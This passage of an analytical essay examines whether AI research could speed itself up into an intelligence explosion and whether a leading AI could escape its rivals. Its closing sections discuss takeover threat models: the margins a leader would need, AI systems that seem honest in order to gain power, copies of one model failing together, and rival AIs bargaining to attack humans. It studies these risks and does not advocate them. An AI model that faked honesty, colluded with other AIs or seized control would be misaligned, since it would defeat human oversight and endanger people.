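The condition can also hold for a while and then fail. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before, so efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They think AI will probably help most where results are easy to check, which includes much of coding and mathematics. Finding software flaws may be another such area, since a working attack proves that the flaw is real. A growth spurt could therefore greatly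 affect security even if AI's usefulness in the wider economy hardly changed.

### Returns to past research

Even before AI does any research, people can estimate how quickly the research gets harder, because human researchers face the same difficulty. Eth and Davidson use *r* for the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. An explosion requires *r* to be above one.

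Eth and Davidson's best data come from image recognition. Epoch AI compared efficiency gains in that field with its number of researchers and estimated *r* at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Similar analyses gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for a standard type of optimisation problem and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. Eth and Davidson conclude that *r* is probably above one for AI software. But headcount is a crude measure of research effort. The image-recognition figure also describes gains in training efficiency, while the number of AI systems a developer can use as researchers depends on how much computing power each one needs to run.

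Progress could still be fast below the threshold. Suppose software takes a month to double when AI first takes over the research, and *r* is 0.7. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. The difference between this and a true explosion might come too late to matter to anyone trying to secure a power grid.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden try to estimate the speed and size of an explosion. The paper was published by Forethought, the research group that also published Eth and Davidson's report. They start from an AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that the company's chips stay the same and that nobody pauses to check what is happening. Then they simulate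 what follows many times, each time choosing random values for the main unknowns.

In about 60% of the simulations, AI made more than three years of progress within one year, and in about 20% it made more than ten. A year of progress means progress at recent rates from chips and software together, so three years would be roughly a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute. These percentages apply only if AI has already automated all AI research, so they are not the chance of an explosion by any particular date.

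The results depend heavily on *r*, for which Davidson and Houlden use a median of 1.2. They get there by starting from the 1.4 for image recognition and adjusting it five times:

- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training can also produce more capable models.
- They raise it to about 4 for improvements that developers make after the main training.
- They lower it to 3, because the computing power for experiments would stop growing.
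- They lower it to 1.7, because researchers could no longer pick up the easy gains that come with ever-larger machines.
- They lower it to 1.2, because they expect returns to worsen as software improves.

Each of these steps is a larger proportional change than the drop from 1.2 to 1 that would turn the acceleration into a slowdown. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact numbers. They also had to guess how much software can improve before it reaches its limits, and their guesses range from a factor of 10^6 to a factor of 10^16.

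Even the milder outcome would leave defenders much less time. If AI progressed three times as fast and people fixed flaws no faster, the share of exposed systems fixed during the adaptation buffer would fall from the 75% calculated earlier to about 37%.

### Estimates from recent progress

Cunningham and colleagues tested their condition on figures from AI companies. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and asked how much one extra point would have to add to research productivity. Their answer depends on two other quantities:

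- Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year, so they put the return to research at one.
- In Epoch's data, a 1% increase in effective compute goes with a gain of about 0.065 index points, which makes the effect of efficiency on capability 6.5 in their units.

Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if each point raised research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research at least 15% more productive to meet that threshold.

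The observed gain seems smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, whereas an average of 15% would require about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain. But 9% is an average, and recent points have probably been worth more than early ones.

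The 15% threshold depends on how fast software is improving. In an Epoch AI newsletter that gives his own views, Anson Ho guesses that algorithms and data together make training about 10 times as efficient each year, with a plausible range from 2 to 50. If the true figure were 10 and research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which the observed 9% would already exceed. This doesn't show that an explosion has begun, but it makes the gap between 9% and 15% much less reassuring.

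Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating research labour as a single quantity. If it were one, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models. Tadepalli thinks that is implausible, so he separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power.

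For AI research to speed itself up without more chips, AI must improve quickly enough in both its efficiency and the range of tasks it can do. If AI only became more efficient, research would soon be held up by the tasks that people still had to do. If it only became able to do more tasks, the same amount of AI labour would be spread across more of them. Tadepalli estimates a return to research for each kind of improvement, and both returns must be above one.

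For capability, he combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. After removing the part of the trend that came from more computing power, he gets a return of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

The return for efficiency is much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year at tasks it can already do, while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. The estimated return is 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52, so a fall of about 7% would put it below the threshold.

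Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover a range of weak and conflicting evidence. His model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which may be the largest obstacle.

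### The computing-power objection

People usually can't tell whether an idea for improving AI works until they try it, and large experiments need many chips. A million AIs doing research on the chips that a thousand people used before would spend much of their time waiting for results. They could choose their experiments more carefully, but later discoveries might need more experiments than earlier ones.

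Economists often describe such a bottleneck with a constant-elasticity formula. Let *K* be the computing power for experiments, *L* the research labour and *Y* the pace of software progress, all equal to one today:

*Y* = [*a* × *K*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight *a* sets how much computing power matters relative to labour. The exponent ρ sets how easily one can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With equal weights and fixed computing power, the pace can then never exceed 0.5^(1/ρ) times today's pace. This limit is 4 times today's pace if ρ is −0.5, and 32 times if ρ is −0.2.

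| Exponent ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 1,000 times the labour (illustrative) | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | 32 times | No maximum |

Any negative exponent eventually stops the acceleration. Once the pace is near its maximum, extra labour adds almost nothing, while new ideas keep getting harder to find. But a great deal of progress can happen before then. In the table, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research ten times as fast when the exponent is −0.2.

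Davidson answered the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of the exponent range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Sceptics had cited an estimate of −0.4 from American manufacturing, which would limit the pace of progress to about six times today's. Davidson thinks such estimates are a poor guide to AI research because they typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of adding more workers, but AI researchers could become cleverer and think faster as well. Finally, estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of labour and machines, and AI researchers who think quickly might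 do this in days or weeks.

Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments, and that better algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that better algorithms don't reduce the compute these need because the largest runs keep growing. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of such experiments the world could run has therefore fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

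His most intuitive argument concerns the maximum speed-up. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, since they could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. He formed this judgement partly by talking to AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply believe the maximum is low. He thinks the exponent is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

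Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year, despite the chip bottleneck. The bottleneck is weaker in his simulations with Houlden than in this estimate, because the simulations use an exponent of zero. He had said a few months before they published that this value was probably a bit too high.

### Two models, opposite answers

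In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If the laboratories responded by using much more of it per employee, that would suggest that computing power and labour can easily replace each other.

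In their basic model, the elasticity is 2.58, meaning that the ratio of computing power to staff rose by about 2.6% for every 1% fall in the relative price of computing power. Because this elasticity is well above one, a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

Their other model counts experiments close in size to the largest training runs, as the sceptic in Davidson's argument does. Those experiments became more expensive as the runs grew, even though each calculation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, a negative value that makes no sense in the model but is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments would achieve nothing.

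The dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year, and some of the data are very rough. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each laboratory used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The estimates would hardly change if the true ratio was different but constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over the years, especially the one based on large experiments.

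Davidson wrote his replies before this paper came out. His point about the falling number of large experiments is still a reason to doubt the second model, but it doesn't explain why the two models give such different results on the same data. For now, the choice between an explosion and a hard limit depends on what kind of experiment one thinks is needed, and 27 data points aren't enough to settle that.

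### Gains that need larger training runs

Chips could also limit progress after researchers have found an improvement, because some improvements work much better in large training runs. Ho describes a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the older design it replaced. In small training runs, the transformer needed about a sixth as much computing power as the older design to do equally well. In runs with 30 times as much computing power, it needed about a twenty-sixth as much.

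If this is typical, researchers have been crediting new ideas with gains that came partly from using old ideas on bigger machines. In the study Ho discusses, most of the measured efficiency gain came from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers would have to find different improvements, and estimates of *r* based on past progress would be too high.

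The evidence for this is limited. The researchers extended results from small experiments to training runs about 100,000 times larger. Ho also thinks better data explains much of recent progress, and it might help without larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found ideas suited to large machines because they expected larger ones every year, and that they would look for other ideas if the number of chips stopped growing.

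Ho considers an explosion less likely than he did before studying the question, but he still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year at about 15%, which is inside Davidson's range. Ho is more sceptical than Davidson, but their estimates are closer than their arguments suggest.

### What the laboratories report

The laboratories' own figures show AI doing much more of the research than a year earlier. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reported that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time at deciding what to do next in AI research, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

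Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its AI research and development is automated. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how automated each kind was. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It used its own models for the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks changed.

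None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving as a result. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast. The whole job then takes 62.5% as long, so the researcher gets 1.6 times as much done. If the researcher also has to wait for experiments, the gain is smaller. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain at Anthropic.

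AI working alone may also run out of ideas sooner than people do. In a METR test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. Cunningham and colleagues observe that this suggests running more copies of current AI would not do much to keep AI research speeding itself up. More capable AI might reach ideas that these agents could not.

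### The most useful measurement

Knowing how fast AI becomes cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance would probably help us predict whether an explosion will happen more than knowing any other single figure. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

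It matters so much because efficiency is usually the harder of his two conditions to meet, and because nobody knows the rate well. Estimates in his sources range from about 9% a year to more than threefold. A laboratory could narrow this range by giving each new model the same research tasks as earlier models and publishing how much computing power each needed to do them equally well. Doing this for models trained with the same amount of computing power would also test how far the gains depend on larger training runs.

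This would not resolve the question of the bottleneck on experiments, which Tadepalli's model ignores. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Because that would be expensive, they also propose varying AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

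Outsiders can measure little of this themselves, because the companies hold the data. A laboratory might see its research accelerating months before it released a model that showed it. Unless the laboratory shared its measurements, everyone else would lose those months of preparation.

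## Whether a faster leader would escape its rivals

The second premise of the crowded-world argument is that many separate parties hold AI almost as capable as the leader's. If AI research speeds itself up, a few months could contain years of progress at today's pace, so the premise could fail even though current leads of a few months seem to support it. Forethought simulated a software intelligence explosion, starting from the point where AI has taken over all AI research. In about 40% of the simulations, AI then made at least three years of progress within four months. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If defenders were still four months behind during such an explosion, the leader's AI could have about 1,000 times the effective compute of theirs.

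### How a constant lag becomes a large margin

This can happen without any jump. Suppose the leader's capability is 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the date in months and *T* is the date when the formula becomes infinite. No real system would follow the formula all the way to *T*, but until then the formula describes smooth, accelerating progress. An identical rival runs three months behind, so its capability is 1/(*T* − *t* + 3).

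| Time left before *T* (illustrative) | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Leader's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.083 | 0.067 | 1.25 times |
| 3 months | 0.33 | 0.17 | 2 times |
| 0.3 months | 3.3 | 0.30 | 11 times |

In the last row, the rival is improving faster than ever and is still exactly three months behind. The margin has grown because the leader made so much progress in those three months.

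Suppose the leader's progress then stops, perhaps because its software is about as good as software can be. The rival continues along the same path and catches up three months later. However, the rival makes most of its progress at the end, so two months after the leader stopped, the leader is still more than four times as capable. The leading AI would therefore have limited time to take over, and less if it needed a larger advantage in capability.

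| Margin a takeover would need (illustrative) | Time for which the leader has at least that margin |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.4 months |
| 4 times | 2.8 months |
| 8 times | 1 month |
| 10 times | 10 days |
| 12 times | Never |

A month might be long enough to gain control of an institution through its computers, but is probably too short to build an army of robots. Smooth growth is therefore most dangerous if some route to power is quick and needs only a moderate lead over rivals.

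The largest margins in this example may not be achievable. The leader's capability rises tenfold in the last 2.7 months, but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that training a new leading model takes about three months. A developer could follow the curve that far only by shortening its training runs or by relying on improvements made after the main training, which are much quicker to make. If it could do neither, and its progress stopped 1.5 months before *T*, its margin would never exceed 3.

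### Software, chips and factories

The size of the margin depends on how far AI can improve before it needs something that takes longer to obtain. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion by what AI has to improve for progress to become very fast. The first needs only better software. The second also needs better chip technology, which AI would design. The third needs many more chips as well, made in factories that AI and robots would build and run.

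| What AI has to improve | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who would have power over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months, to train a model | 50% | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States |
| Software and chip technology | Many months, to fit out factories and make enough of the new chips | 75% | The same owners, and indirectly chip suppliers in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
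| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years, to build factories | 90% | All of these, and much of the world's industry, probably including China and the Gulf states |

Progress accelerates, as the term is used here, if each advance of a given size takes less time than the one before. The odds are very rough, and they assume that AI has already automated the work in question and that regulation or war doesn't interfere. They rise from row to row because each kind of explosion adds another source of improvement. For example, robots that can build robots would double their output whenever their numbers doubled, so even slightly better designs would make growth accelerate.

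A software explosion could concentrate power because the leader would need very little from anyone else. It could secretly improve its AI on the chips it already had, and use each improvement to find the next. According to Davidson and colleagues, one country or even one company could end up far ahead of all its rivals if the explosion were large enough.

If progress depends on new chips, the leader has to deal with companies that also supply its rivals and can refuse its orders. Large orders and new factories are hard to hide. Above all, the leader has to wait for new factories, and a rival six months behind in software could catch up completely before the next one was finished.

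An explosion could also happen in stages. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software improves about 1,000-fold very quickly, and then progress slows until there are more and better chips. The leader would have a large margin for a while and then probably lose most of it. In another, software improves at least a million-fold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to make chips and build factories much faster. The leader would then hardly have to wait for more chips, and its rivals might never catch up. Which scenario happens depends largely on how much software can improve, which Davidson and colleagues put at roughly 12 factors of ten, with large uncertainty.

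The second premise could be false even if an explosion spreads power widely, because the companies with influence over the leader might all be running the leader's AI.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

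| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

On these figures, no developer is close to having more than all the others combined. The other four together had about 2.5 times as much as OpenAI. Epoch AI also thinks that most of the world's AI computing power probably isn't used for frontier AI, so governments could redirect a large reserve to defence, or the leader could try to rent it.

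AI companies' shares of computing power can change quickly. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, and according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year.

Ownership of computing power is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and Epoch AI reports that their share has been falling. The closely matched rivals are therefore mostly American, and a single government could give orders to most of them.

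OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips. Davidson and colleagues say that the owners of chips and algorithms would control a software explosion, but for these two labs, those owners are different companies. Microsoft, for example, could in principle shut down the servers that OpenAI rents from it. Google DeepMind uses its parent company's chips, so no outside owner could do the same to it. But a chip owner can intervene only if it notices that something is wrong, and an AI doing secret research could look much like an ordinary customer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends deliberately creating this kind of dependence by spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply across democratic countries.

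An unequal supply of chips can matter more than a head start. Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that a rival is level with the leader 12 months before *T* but has half as many chips, and therefore makes each advance half as fast. By the time the leader stops, it is about 20 times as capable as the rival, which needs almost another year to catch up. That is worse for the rival than having equal chips and starting three months behind.

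However, halving the number of chips may not halve the pace of research. The economic model of rival AI programmes in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a developer needs four times as much computing power to do research twice as fast. A rival with half the chips would then work at about 71% of the leader's pace. The leader would end up about 12 times as capable as the rival, which would need almost five months to catch up.

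### Why cheaper training doesn't close the gap

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the developer with the largest budget still gets the best AI even as any given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach. Falling training costs help followers because more developers can afford the old level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect. But every developer, including the leader, also gets more from its existing budget, which the paper calls the performance effect.

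Suppose a dangerous capability would cost $10 billion to train today and that the cost falls tenfold each year. A developer with $1 billion to spend can afford it after one year, a company with $100 million after two, and a small group with $1 million after four. By then, the first developer's $1 billion buys 1,000 times as much training as the capability needs, so the small group has the capability but is no closer to the frontier.

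Actual leaders have further advantages. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest spenders have increased their budgets faster than others and have stopped publishing their best methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but published almost none of these details about GPT-4 in 2023.

Followers catch up when better performance stops being useful. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so it hardly matters who has the best one. Some defensive jobs may be similar. Once an AI can reliably tell whether a machine has a particular security patch, a cleverer AI would do that job no better. But Pilz and colleagues also point out that when value comes only from beating an opponent, as in high-speed trading, a very small lead can bring very large rewards. A struggle between an AI attempting a takeover and the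 AIs opposing it would be closer to trading than to recognising digits.

The recent record is more favourable to the followers. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) used data from LM Arena, a site where people compare models' answers side by side. They found that developers improved most on the types of tasks where they were behind, and that a growing number of models competed near the top. Developers also kept their distinct strengths, which would help defenders because AIs with different strengths are less likely to miss the same things.

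It is doubtful whether this pattern would hold during an intelligence explosion. In the mathematical model that Raman and colleagues use to explain it, performance can converge because of diminishing returns, so a developer that is ahead needs more resources for its next improvement than one that is behind. During an explosion, being ahead would reduce the resources needed for the next improvement.

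### Copying the leader

Most followers can learn from the leader instead of discovering everything themselves. They hire its staff, study what it publishes, train their models on its models' answers, and sometimes steal from it. A leader that wanted to escape its rivals could prevent some of this.

The leader could stop selling its best model, which would prevent rivals from training on the model's answers and free a lot of chips. OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Moving all of it to research would double the amount available, which on Gan's assumption would make research about 41% faster. Suppose the leader in the earlier illustration does this 12 months before *T*, while an equally well-equipped rival three months behind keeps selling. The leader's margin then peaks at 22 times instead of 11, and the rival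 needs more than six months to catch up instead of three.

The rival could respond by doing the same. A company that stopped selling would also lose the income that pays for its chips, so it would need patient investors or government backing. It could compromise by selling an older model and keeping the best one for its own research.

Outsiders might not know this was happening. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that if developers use advanced AI internally to automate AI research, governments and the public will not be able to see how fast progress has become, and so cannot prepare for it. Developers already hold back some models. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview but announced it, so rivals at least knew what was possible.

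A leader can shorten its own lead by revealing that an approach works. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), OpenAI made models like its o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing o1 and publishing a graph of how it improved with more computing power. Rivals then knew which direction to search. They might have found it anyway, since several laboratories with similar chips and staff are often working on the same problems.

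Staff who change jobs carry methods with them, and Pilz and colleagues thought this had become the main way efficiency improvements spread. Job changes may spread less knowledge during an explosion. If AI systems make most of the discoveries, an employee who leaves will understand only a small part of what the company knows, and in a fast-moving field that part will soon be out of date.

Theft could shorten a lead much more abruptly. A rival that stole the leader's model would be behind only by the time it took to copy the model and get it running. But with a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run only about a tenth as many copies. If the stolen model were the dangerous one, the theft would also add little support to the crowded-world argument, because the rival's copies couldn't be trusted to oppose a takeover either.

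### When the leader pauses

A leader might also slow down or stop, for instance to make its AI safer. How quickly rivals would then catch up depends on how much of their progress came from the leader.

In Gan's model, a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's discoveries, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. As the follower gets closer to a leader that has stopped, it has less and less left to absorb. It therefore takes longer to catch up than its lag suggests. If a follower was keeping pace and got a share *s* of its progress from the leader, and its own research continues at a constant speed, Gan's formula can be written as:

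catch-up time = lag × ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / *s*

By this estimate, a follower 6 months behind would take 6 months if it copied nothing from the leader, about 8 months if half of its progress came from the leader, and about 12 months if 80% did.

This makes today's leads harder to interpret. A rival that copies and a rival that does its own research can both be six months behind, but the copier would fall behind much faster if the leader stopped publishing and selling and began an explosion in secret. In Gan's main example, which also lets progress accelerate, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader and does its own research at about 13% of the leader's full speed. It takes 12 months to catch a leader that stops advancing, while an equally distant follower with as much computing power as the leader takes 4.4 months.

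In the same example, the leader could avoid being overtaken by spending only about 0.9% of its computing power on capability research, although its lead would still shrink. Stopping this research altogether becomes riskier over time, because both sides keep adding chips. If both sides paused for a year and the follower then secretly resumed, it would catch up in 8.6 months instead of 12. After a two-year pause, it would take 5.7 months.

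A leader that is overtaken can also recover. Gan describes a case in which the leader pauses for three years and the follower passes it. After restarting, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because the follower has nobody left to copy once it is in first place.

Gan fitted these figures to a scenario and does not present them as estimates for any real country or company. Nobody has measured how much of any laboratory's progress comes from its rivals. Such a measurement would be far more useful for judging a crowded world's resilience than another measurement of how many months the rivals are behind.

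A pause makes the world more crowded but not necessarily safer. Gan assumes the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If so, a careful leader that waited too long would let a less careful developer build the most dangerous AI first.

### Outgrowing everyone else

In all these examples, rivals catch up once progress stops. Forethought considers whether one country could instead use its lead in AI to grow until the rest of the world no longer mattered economically. This would not itself be an AI takeover, but an AI that controlled such a country would face far fewer near-equals.

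The basic argument is that advanced AI and robots would let a country turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output. The larger an economy became, the faster it would grow. A leading country would therefore keep pulling further ahead, as a leading AI would in Buterin's warning about faster-than-exponential growth.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade grow as a single bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to grow on its own, the rest of the world could outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to succeed. Forethought thinks this is possible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

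A bloc with a majority of world output would become dominant only after enormous growth. Suppose a bloc starts with 55% of world output and doesn't trade with the others, and each side's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. When the bloc has grown tenfold, its share is 76%. To reach 99%, it has to grow about 440-fold, while the others grow about fivefold.

No country makes everything it needs, least of all advanced chips, so cutting off trade would be expensive at first. Forethought thinks a leader could accept this cost, or reduce trade gradually, if its economy was about to start doubling at least once a year.

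The spread of technology is a stronger objection. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would have good reasons to sell their services abroad. Their AI might show workers in Germany how to build advanced robots in existing factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks an American-led bloc acting against authoritarian countries, or a small group that had seized power, would be more likely to make that effort than an ordinary government.

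Foreign factories might not have this effect. The leader could keep its best AI for itself and sell a weaker version, and a far more capable AI's inventions might be too difficult to copy before they became obsolete. Forethought says it is least sure about how fast technology would spread.

A single company would have a harder time than a country, although it would be better at keeping its secrets. Forethought imagines a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories, robots and other equipment. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's equipment doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion after nine months. If it doubled once a year, Forethought's estimate for the period just after AI can do all human work, it would be worth only about $1.7 trillion by then. Forethought first thought the company would probably fail, but later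 came to see its success as more plausible, because a software explosion might already have produced much more capable AI by the time the company started building.

The company would have longer to outgrow the world if it could keep its rivals from catching up in AI. Forethought suggests it might buy most of the world's AI chips, lobby for rules that favoured it, or sabotage other developers. In the earlier illustration, if the leader halved its rival's pace of research when its own progress stopped, the rival would need six months to catch up instead of three, and the leader would be at least eight times as capable as the rival for almost two months instead of one. But each of these moves would give governments and rivals a reason to act against the company while they still could.

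## Whether weaker AI systems would resist, wait or join

The fifth premise of the crowded-world argument is that enough of the weaker AI systems, and of the people who run them, would resist a takeover attempt. Even if the other four premises are true, an attack could succeed if those systems joined it, if the attacker waited until resistance was weak, or if people saw the danger coming and did little about it.

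### Copies that fail together

Many of the weaker systems would probably be copies of a few models. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that there might be only one to five leading companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its best models. He said "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything.

Suppose five AI systems guard a power grid, and each has a 5% chance of helping an attacker instead of raising the alarm. If their choices are independent, all five will help the attacker about once in three million cases, but if they are copies that always behave alike, all five will help once in twenty. Dung and Mai make the same point about combining several AI safety methods.

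In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described how AI systems that seek influence could spread through a whole society. Developers train AI by trying a huge number of behaviors and keeping those that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own sake would also score well, because doing good work is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he thought they would be very hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best strategy for a system that wants power.

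At first these systems would sell useful services and give sensible advice. A few would misbehave openly, such as an automated company that ran off with its investors' money. Eventually people would depend on AI so heavily that they could not recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail at once. Systems that had behaved well only because it served their goals would then have more to gain by seizing what they could. A local shock might set off the first failures, which would push other systems into situations their training had not covered. There might also be no visible disaster, and military leaders might simply find one day that their automated forces ignored an order.

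Kokotajlo considers "correlated automation failure" a euphemism. In the comments on his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he said he was imagining powerful AI systems launching a coup together.

The most influential AI systems would also have the most to lose from chaos, so they might police the others. All the world's leaders could launch coups on the same day, but nobody expects them to. A general collapse of obedience, however, requires little planning. As the central government in early twentieth-century China lost its hold over its military commanders, many of them became warlords without any strong agreement among themselves.

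A correlated failure would break different premises depending on the systems involved. If they are copies of one model with a shared plan, the attacker is much larger than it looked and the crowd opposing it is much smaller. If they are different models, the result is a takeover by many AIs, which the argument doesn't rule out.

### Bargains between different AIs

AIs with different developers and aims could also make a deal. Yudkowsky and Soares expect advanced AIs to bargain with one another and leave people out. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) discusses this worry alongside *Gaming the Future*, a more hopeful book from the Foresight Institute, which predicts that a variety of AIs would reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution. On Yudkowsky's view, the AIs might respect these checks with one another but act towards people like a government with no limits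 on its power.

He argues that sufficiently advanced AIs could predict one another's decisions well enough to know which of them would keep a promise. People could not understand an AI's reasoning that well, so they could not take part on the same terms.

The AIs would not need to want the same things to join in an attack. Suppose two rival AIs each expect to control 1% of the world's resources if people remain in charge. If they attack together, they have a 50% chance of winning, and they would then split everything equally. Attacking therefore raises each AI's expected share from 1% to 25%. The two would have something to bargain over unless any gain for one was an equal loss for the other.

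But each AI has to trust the other to keep quiet. Suppose people promise 10% of all resources to any AI that reports the plot, and one report is enough to defeat it. An AI that is certain of its partner should stay silent, because 25% is better than 10%. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its partner will report the plot, staying silent is worth only 5%, so it should report too. The same is true whenever it puts that chance above 60%, provided it believes that people would keep their promise.

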